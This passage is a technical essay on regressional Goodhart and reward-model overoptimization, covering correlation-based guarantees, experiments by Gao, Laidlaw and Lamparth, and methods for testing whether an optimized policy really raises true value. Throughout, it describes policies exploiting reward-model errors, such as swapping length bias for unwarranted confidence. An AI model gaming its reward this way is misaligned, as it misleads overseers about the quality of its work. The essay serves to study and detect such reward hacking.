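Thomas and Kwa say their post studies regressional Goodhart, and they list reasons to expect error (X) to depend on true value (V). Complicated plans may have larger effects on the world and also be harder to evaluate, so both V and X would vary more among these plans. Some excellent plans may be unusually easy to evaluate, as when a computer can check a formal proof. In the comments, one of them called independence reasonable "as a toy model", though probably false in real life. They also granted that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall, but found it more interesting to show that optimization can fail even when error and true value are independent.

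This is a fair defence of the theorems but not of applying them to a trained system. If strong optimization fails under independence with heavy-tailed errors, that is a warning, but its success under independence with light-tailed errors gives little reassurance about a system that might enter a new domain.

Dependence between V and X can also help. One commenter suggested replacing the independent variables with an elliptical distribution, whose density is constant along ellipses in the plane of V and X. In the post's example, V and X are independent, their densities fall like exp(−√|x|), and V has half the scale of X. Average true value then returns to its base level as the threshold rises. In an elliptical distribution with similarly heavy tails and the same difference in scale, G(u) is the straight line u/5, so true value keeps rising with the score, because extreme errors now tend to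 come with extreme true values. The reply was that this seems less natural, because a feature that makes people approve irrationally probably doesn't also have a huge effect on quality.

A commenter objected to treating training and selection as alike by default. The reply was that in Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimization and overoptimization happened at the same relative rate with reinforcement learning as with selection, so we should presume that training does about as well as selection until someone shows otherwise.

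This is compatible with reinforcement learning's larger KL divergence, since much of the extra divergence may, like the greeting, not affect quality. It is also some evidence that same-score preferences did little net harm in those experiments. But averages can match even if G(u) has changed, if gains at some scores offset losses at others. The experiments also don't settle Kosoy's objection, because a chatbot that writes single answers has far fewer ways to enter a new domain than an agent that can influence the people who judge it.

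### A guarantee from correlation alone

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee, their Theorem 5.1, that requires neither independence nor selection on the score. Let r be the correlation between proxy score and true value under the base distribution, and let a be the rise in average proxy score, measured in base standard deviations. Let χ² be the policy's χ² divergence, the base average of (w − 1)². Then

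gain in average V ≥ (1/r) · [a − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where the gain is also in base standard deviations. The theorem assumes that r is positive and that the policy produces nothing that the base model never produces. The bound is informative only if χ² is finite.

The proof is short. Rescale the score and the true value to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base distribution, and call them u and v. For any quantity q, optimization changes the average by E[(w − 1) · q], where E is the average over base outputs. Apply this to q = u − rv, whose base variance is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average can change by at most √χ² times √(1 − r²). Since the average of u − rv changes by a minus r times the gain in true value,

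a − r · gain ≤ √((1 − r²) · χ²),

and solving for the gain gives the theorem.

The proof does not require w to be a function of the score, so the guarantee also holds for an algorithm that favors some outputs over others with the same score. For the three optimized policies in the table of coin policies, it gives lower bounds on average true value of 0.54, 0.46 and 0.36, and the actual averages are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40. All three have the same average score, but χ² rises from 0.33 to 0.90.

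The theorem excludes entirely new outputs, and its bound is much weaker when the policy produces nearly new ones. Suppose some strange kind of output makes up one in a million base outputs but one in a hundred of the policy's. These outputs add about 100 to χ² but only about 0.09 nats to KL divergence. Even with a base correlation of 0.9, a χ² of 100 makes the bound subtract about 4.4 standard deviations from the rise in score. A χ² penalty strongly discourages such a policy, while a KL penalty has little effect on it.

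Comparing actions alone is not enough for an agent that acts over many steps, so Laidlaw and colleagues apply χ² to the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations as well as actions. In their glucose example, a policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the base policy takes similar actions at every step, but the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no form of penalty on action distributions can guarantee a bound of this kind. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one reply and stops, but they can differ when it holds a conversation or uses tools.

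The occupancy measure covers some cases where the agent changes the world, because those changes appear as changes in the situations it encounters. This works only if the score and the true value are fixed for each combination of situation and action. In the tutoring example, the description of the situation would have to include whether the quiz questions have leaked.

### What independence adds to the guarantee

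In the Gaussian example, r is about 0.71. If exponential weighting raises the average score by *a* standard deviations, then χ² = exp(*a*²) − 1, and the actual gain in true value is *a*/√2. The next table compares this actual gain with the gain the theorem guarantees.

| Rise in proxy score (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed gain in V | Actual gain in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
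| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.72 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 53.6 | −4.5 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 8,102 | −86 | 2.12 |

The guaranteed gain is highest, at about 0.19, when the score rises by 0.7 standard deviations. It becomes negative once the rise exceeds 1.12 standard deviations, or 0.63 nats. Beyond that point, the theorem no longer rules out a loss, although the actual gain keeps growing.

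The guarantee also depends on how the optimizer reaches a given score. One method weights outputs in proportion to how far they score above the mean and gives no weight to those below it. This raises the average score by 1.25 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees that true value rises by at least 0.31. Exponential weighting with the same rise in score has a larger χ², so the theorem guarantees only that true value falls by no more than 0.18. In this example, both methods actually raise true value by 0.89, so the first method's better guarantee only adds protection in case the Gaussian assumptions are false.

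Part of the gap between guaranteed and actual gains comes from the way the inequality combines its terms. Splitting v into ru and a remainder uncorrelated with the score gives a sharper bound from the same assumptions:

gain in average V ≥ ra − √((1 − r²) · (χ² − a²)).

This bound is 0.11 instead of 0.10 for a rise of 1 standard deviation, and −3.57 instead of −4.5 for a rise of 2.

No further improvement is possible in that second case, because there is a base distribution that reaches −3.57 exactly. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an output's score exceeds the average, keep z normally distributed, and let true value depend on it as follows:

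V = 0.9079z + 0.1004 − 0.1004 · exp(2z − 2).

True value rises with the score up to about z = 1.75 and then falls steeply, dropping below the base average of 0 at about z = 2.6. Only about 1 base output in 200 scores above that point. The optimizer in this case selects on the score alone, through exponential weighting. Once it has raised the average score by 2 standard deviations, 27% of outputs score above that point, and the worst of them bring average true value down to −3.57.

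The scores here have the same distribution as in the Gaussian example. The means and variances of the true values and errors are also unchanged, and the correlation between score and true value is still 0.71. The error is uncorrelated with true value but not independent of it.

If V and X were also independent, the gain would be fully determined. Harald Cramér proved that if two independent variables add up to a normal variable, both must be normal. So with normal scores and a correlation of 0.71, independent V and X must be the two normal variables of the original example. The gain from the same optimization is then 1.41, whereas the correlation alone guarantees only that the gain is at least −3.57.

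## How to test the assumption on an optimized policy

Proxy scores alone cannot show whether optimization raised or lowered true value, so the test requires measuring V on the policy's outputs. The policy can then be compared with the base model on average true value, then on true value at equal scores, and finally on the correlations among V, X and U. The correlations come last because they are the easiest to misread.

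### Measure true value on both sets of outputs

To test the assumption, an evaluator samples several answers to each prompt from the base model and from the optimized policy, then records U and V for every answer. V has to come from something other than the reward model, such as an answer key, a test suite for code or careful human ratings. Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. Both models should get the same prompts, since a difference in prompt difficulty would otherwise look like an effect of training.

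Random base answers mostly have middling scores, while the policy's answers may nearly all have high ones. Scoring an answer is much easier than measuring its V, so a developer can score many base answers and measure V mainly on the high-scoring ones. In the Gaussian example, studying 100 base answers that score above 4 takes about 43,000 scores but only 100 measurements of V. Choosing answers by score doesn't distort the relation of V to U, but it does distort the base average of V, which needs a separate random sample.

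### Compare average true value

If error is independent of true value in the base model, and training only reweights outputs by an increasing function of their score, then average true value V can't fall. So if the policy's average V is clearly below the base model's, at least one of these assumptions is false, though the comparison doesn't show which.

With 1,000 answers from each model, all marked right or wrong, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most about 2.2 percentage points, so a fall of 2 points could be noise but a fall of 10 would be decisive. The guarantee applies to each prompt separately, so a fall on one kind of prompt is enough to refute the pair of assumptions. The developer should choose which kind to test in advance, because the worst of 50 categories will often show a fall by chance.

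Laidlaw and colleagues made this comparison in five environments. In each, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy, no regularization | Best regularized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
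| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Unregularized training lowered the true reward below its base level in all five cases, so a positive correlation in the base model offers little protection by itself. The last column shows that the same proxies could still be useful, but it somewhat overstates the benefit of regularization because it reports the best of several penalty strengths, chosen using the true reward. A developer who has only the proxy couldn't choose the penalty strength this way.

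These results say less about independence than they may seem to. Only the RLHF environment involves single answers that an optimizer could reweight by score. A policy that controls traffic has to pass through one situation to reach another, so it can't simply make high-scoring situations more common and leave everything else in proportion. In the pandemic simulator, error and true value are probably dependent by construction. The proxy leaves out the political cost of certain decisions. If C is that cost and H is everything else in the true reward, then V = H − C, U = H and X = C, so

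Cov(X, V) = Cov(C, H) − Var(C).

If a proxy omits a cost, its error is generally related to true value, because the cost is part of both. The correlation is negative unless costly decisions also improve the rest of the reward by enough to compensate.

A decline from a peak is weaker evidence than a fall below the base level. The best-known example comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which the "gold" reward model that stood in for true value had 6 billion parameters. Its scores also labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 90,000 of which were available to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed the curve

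gold score = d · (α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. According to the formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its base level at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Between those two points, optimization is doing harm relative to milder optimization, but the no-loss guarantee still holds.

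Kwa and colleagues attribute this decline to dependence between error and true value, because the open reward models they examined looked light-tailed.

Under best-of-n or threshold selection, a decline in average true value and light-tailed error don't together prove that the error depends on true value. Suppose that V is standard normal and that the error is too, except that the reward model adds 10 points to a random 1% of answers for reasons unrelated to their quality. This error is light-tailed and independent of V. A threshold of 3 keeps 2.7% of answers and raises average true value to 1.10. A threshold of 6 keeps 1%, nearly all of them answers that received the extra 10 points, and average true value drops to 0.01. At a threshold of 14, which one answer in 43,000 passes, it rises to 2.21. The theorems about light tails describe the limit, so they allow a large drop at lower thresholds.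 A histogram of these scores would show a small second cluster around 10, so this example is unlikely to explain the reward models in the experiment.

### Compare true value at the same score

The next comparison separates the two assumptions. For a given prompt, let p(u) and p′(u) be the shares of base and policy answers with score u, and let G(u) and G′(u) be their average true values at that score. The change in average true value splits exactly into

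Σ [p′(u) − p(u)] · G(u) + Σ p′(u) · [G′(u) − G(u)].

The first sum is the effect of the change in scores, calculated as if answers with equal scores had kept their base proportions. The second sum is the effect of any change in quality at equal scores, and is zero if training only selected on the score.

In the coin example, average true value fell from 0.50 to 0.40 under the policy that favoured error 9 to 1 among answers with equal scores. The change in scores raised it by 0.17, and the change among answers with equal scores lowered it by 0.27. A developer who saw only the overall fall might have blamed dependence between V and X in the base model, where they are independent.

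The next table shows how to interpret the two parts when the policy favours higher scores throughout. A developer can check this condition by seeing whether p′(u)/p(u) rises with u.

| Effect of the change in scores | Effect at equal scores | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | About zero | Error and true value were dependent in the base model |
| Negative | Clearly positive or negative | They were dependent, and training also did more than select on the score |
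| Positive | Clearly positive or negative | Training did more than select on the score; base independence remains possible |
| Positive | About zero | Neither assumption is ruled out |

The last row does not confirm independence, since a well-calibrated reward model, whose errors depend on true value, would produce the same result.

The comparison has to be made separately for each prompt. Suppose two prompts, A and B, are equally common, and answers scoring 5 are always good on A and always bad on B. If 20% of base answers to A and 2% of base answers to B score 5, then 91% of the base answers with that score are good. A policy that always reaches a score of 5 on both prompts would lower that share to 50%, even though a 5 still means the same thing on each prompt.

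A developer can pair each policy answer with a base answer to the same prompt that has nearly the same score, and measure V on both. Some policy answers will have no match because no base answer in the sample scores that high. The results should include the share of unmatched answers. If it is 60%, the comparison covers only 40% of the policy's answers, and probably the less worrying ones.

Best-of-n can't change true value at a given score, so whatever made the gold score decline under best-of-n was already present among the base model's rare high-scoring answers. The cause could be the dependence proposed by Kwa and colleagues or an unusual distribution of independent errors. For reinforcement learning, the cause could also have arisen during training. The reinforcement learning runs don't contradict Kwa and colleagues' theorem about the KL-regularized optimum, since Gao's team set the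 KL penalty to zero in all but one set of runs.

The same experiments include a rough version of the equal-score comparison. At the same average proxy score, reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n but later reached a higher peak. This hints that training did more than select on the proxy score, with effects that were harmful at first and helpful later. The evidence is weak because two policies with the same average proxy score can have different spreads of scores, and that alone can make their average true values differ.

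### Read correlations last

A fall in the correlation between U and V rules out very little, because simply selecting for a high score can more than halve the correlation while raising true value.

The correlation between X and V has a further problem, because developers calculate the error by subtracting a measurement of V from the score. Suppose that a rater reports V + e, where e is random noise. The calculated error is then U − (V + e) = X − e. The noise enters the two quantities with opposite signs, so

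Cov(X − e, V + e) = Cov(X, V) − Var(e).

If V and X are independent with variance 1 and the rating noise has variance 0.5, the measured correlation is −0.33. The developer would wrongly conclude that error depends on true value in the base model, when the correlation comes only from inconsistent ratings. The developer can avoid this by collecting two separate ratings of each answer, calculating the error from one, and correlating it with the other. If the noise in the two ratings is independent, the covariance between that error and the other rating is Cov(X, V) on average. Rating noise that averages zero does not bias the comparison of averages or the comparison at equal scores, which is another reason to make those comparisons first.

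To find the correlation between X and V that selection on the score alone would produce, a developer can reweight the base sample to match the policy's scores on each prompt. This expected correlation generally differs from both zero and the base value, because selection itself changes the correlation. If the policy's measured correlation clearly differs from the expected one, training did more than select on the score.

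Reweighting base-model answers works only for mild optimization. A reweighted sample of N answers is about as informative as N/(1 + χ²) answers sampled directly from the policy, where χ² is the policy's χ² divergence from the base model. In the Gaussian example, 10,000 base answers are equivalent to about 183 direct samples for a KL-regularized optimum at 2 nats, and to about one at 4.5 nats.

### Check with a second evaluator

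Careful measurements of V are often too expensive to make in bulk. A developer may then use a second evaluator that played no part in training, such as another reward model or a different group of raters. Write its score as U₂ = V + X₂. If X₂ is independent of V and X taken together in the base model, and training didn't respond to X₂, the joint distribution after optimization is

p(v, x) · p(x₂) · w(v, x),

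where w is the reweighting function. The factor for X₂ stands apart from the others, so its distribution is the same as before. Any change in average U₂ is then an unbiased estimate of the change in average V. This holds even if V and X are dependent in the base model, and even if training favoured some answers over others with equal scores.

For example, with the threshold at two standard deviations, the average optimized score is 3.36 and the average true value is 1.68. The optimized score overstates the gain by a factor of two because selection favours answers whose scores are too high. The second evaluator's average is also 1.68, no matter how noisy its scores for individual answers are.

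It isn't enough for X₂ to be independent of V and of X separately. In the coin example, let X₂ be 1 when V and X differ and 0 when they match. Knowing either V or X alone gives no information about X₂. But selecting for a score of at least 1 raises the average of X₂ from 1/2 to 2/3, so the second evaluator's score rises by twice the true gain.

Shared errors are the more common problem. If both evaluators overrate confident answers, selecting on one evaluator's score also selects for the other evaluator's errors. Suppose that in the Gaussian example their errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. The second evaluator's average after selection is then 2.52 instead of 1.68, so it overstates the gain by half. Both scores can even rise while the answers get worse. If the policy moves to answers that are 1 point worse but that both evaluators overrate by 2 points more than before, both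 scores rise by 1.

Disagreement between the evaluators is therefore more informative than agreement. If the optimized score rises and the second one doesn't, much of the increase is probably error. If both rise, the answers may have improved, or the evaluators may share an error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied this problem in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary data could disagree sharply about an optimized policy's answers. A policy trained against one reward model might show no improvement when scored by another trained on the same data. Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, helped more when the models had different random seeds in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But no ensemble removed the problem, because its members sometimes made the same mistakes.

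Algebra gives the same limit. If k reward models have errors with equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, averaging the models multiplies the error variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. With ρ = 0.5, averaging ten models reduces the variance only to 55% of a single model's, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. Once a reward model is added to the ensemble, it is also no longer an independent check on the policy. A second evaluator loses its independence too, though more slowly, if a team uses it every week to decide which version of a policy to keep.

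An evaluator called "true" or "gold" can still be wrong. In the RLHF environment of Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward was a larger reward model. They didn't train a policy on it for comparison because they found that it too could be hacked with enough optimization. Gao's team warn that results from their artificial setting may not carry over to human judgement, for instance because reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

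Human raters also make errors, and these may be systematic. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same chatbot responses using the same criteria. The reliability of a single rater was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers used interviews to trace the disagreements to incompatible clinical frameworks. Averaging the ratings of more psychiatrists who share a framework would make the results more consistent but not more accurate.

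### Check the right outputs

A developer who finds that a reward model overrates long answers may correct the score for length and then check the correction on a standard set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues study what such a check can establish, and call the distribution of checked answers the audit distribution. Their typical correction fits the score to several features of the answers, such as length and confidence, and subtracts the part that the fit attributes to length. The corrected score therefore has no remaining linear reliance on length on the audit distribution, but the policy may write quite different answers.

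A simplified version of their closed-form example shows what can go wrong. In the base model, length L, confidence C and substance S are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and C and S are independent. True value is S, and the reward model's score is L + C + S. At the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1, each feature's average rises by its covariance with the score in the base model. Subtracting L from the score therefore changes average confidence by −Cov(L, C) and average true value by −Cov(L, S). The table applies this to four base models.

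| Cov(L, C) | Cov(L, S) | Change in confidence | Change in true value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Suppose the developer checks the correction on answers that other models wrote. Those answers and their features, scores and true values are the same whichever of the four base models the developer goes on to train, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the four outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues prove this as a general impossibility theorem that covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlation with true reward and every other quantity that depends only on the audit distribution.

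The bias substitution row also has a lesson about independence. Before the correction, the error is L + C, which has a covariance of 0.3 with true value. Afterwards it is C, which is fully independent of true value. The correction has thus produced exactly the kind of error that the theorems assume, and average true value at the optimum falls from 1.3 to 1.0. Length was a useful signal in this base model because longer answers had more substance. (Both figures are above the base average of 0, so this "failure" is relative to training with the uncorrected score.)

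Almost half of that loss occurs because the corrected score varies less, so the same β moves the policy only 1.0 nats from the base model instead of 1.3. If the developer lowered β until the policy had moved 1.3 nats again, average true value would be 1.14. Ranking accuracy can't detect such effects, because multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the optimal policy but not the rankings. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a correction.

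The impossibility theorem is narrower than its wording might suggest. It compares several base models while holding the audit distribution fixed, so the audited answers can't all be typical of the model in training. A developer who audits the base model's own answers and measures V on them knows the covariances in the table and can use them to predict all four outcomes. The remaining obstacles are that high-scoring answers are rare and that training may do more than select on the score.

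According to a companion theorem, one can tell the outcomes apart given the distributions of answers from the policies trained with and without the correction. This is nearly true by definition, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by the changes in average true value and average features between those two policies. The theorem is useful in practice as a list of what to measure. Applying it still requires measuring true value and listing the features that might shift, and a bias missing from the list will go unnoticed.

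A reward model that scores well on a benchmark can still train a weak policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, produced the weakest policy. They also cite a 2026 finding that high scores on its successor, RewardBench 2, may not carry over to training when the reward model and the policy come from different base models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) reported that existing benchmarks correlated only weakly with the performance of optimized policies. They advised drawing test answers from a variety of models. They also cautioned against designing benchmarks only to track overoptimization, because the designs that tracked it most closely were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream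 performance.

### What happens when developers correct for length

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published length corrections on five reward models with best-of-n selection. One, which fits a smooth curve of score against length, seemed to work very well when they pooled the answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

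Within individual prompts, however, all four state-of-the-art reward models ended with a negative correlation on AlpacaEval, and for three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five reward models ended with a positive correlation, and for the same four it was stronger than before. The near-zero pooled correlation had concealed biases among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers best-of-n compares.

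The corrections had mixed effects on quality. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell below its original level in two cases and rose in two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points in one case. The pooled check could not identify the cases in which the corrections did harm.

A training experiment tested a simpler remedy, which was to subtract λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (pieces of words) in an answer. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with a Skywork reward model, using three values of λ and four training runs for each.

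| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their base levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues interpret them as bias substitution, in which a policy that can no longer raise its reward through length does so by sounding confident instead. They note that hedging makes answers longer and that reward models tend to favour confident answers.

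The experiment gives better evidence that the penalty had a causal role than that this mechanism explains it. Shorter answers may be less accurate because the chatbot works through less of the problem before committing to an answer, with higher confidence as a side effect. The training runs also showed no statistically significant change on a test of flattery, although a length penalty might be expected to encourage it. This expectation comes from a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to people describing personal conflicts, in which responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt.

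A fall of 15 percentage points takes TriviaQA accuracy well below its base level, but this alone doesn't refute independence in the base model. Training used prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback, and the no-loss guarantee applies only where the policy favours answers with higher scores. Using the result as a test would require scoring the TriviaQA answers with the penalized reward and checking that the policy had raised those scores.

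Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation. Another twelve measured the trained policy's answers and reported an improvement, but did not report changes across a stated list of other biases. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in true reward on a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence on the policy's answers.

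The conclusion that no surveyed method provides enough evidence to certify success depends on a demanding standard, which requires every other listed bias to stay the same. A correction that makes answers better and slightly more confident would not meet this standard, but a developer might reasonably use the correction anyway. The thirteen works that did not measure a policy's answers have a more basic gap, because they do not show whether the answers became better or worse.
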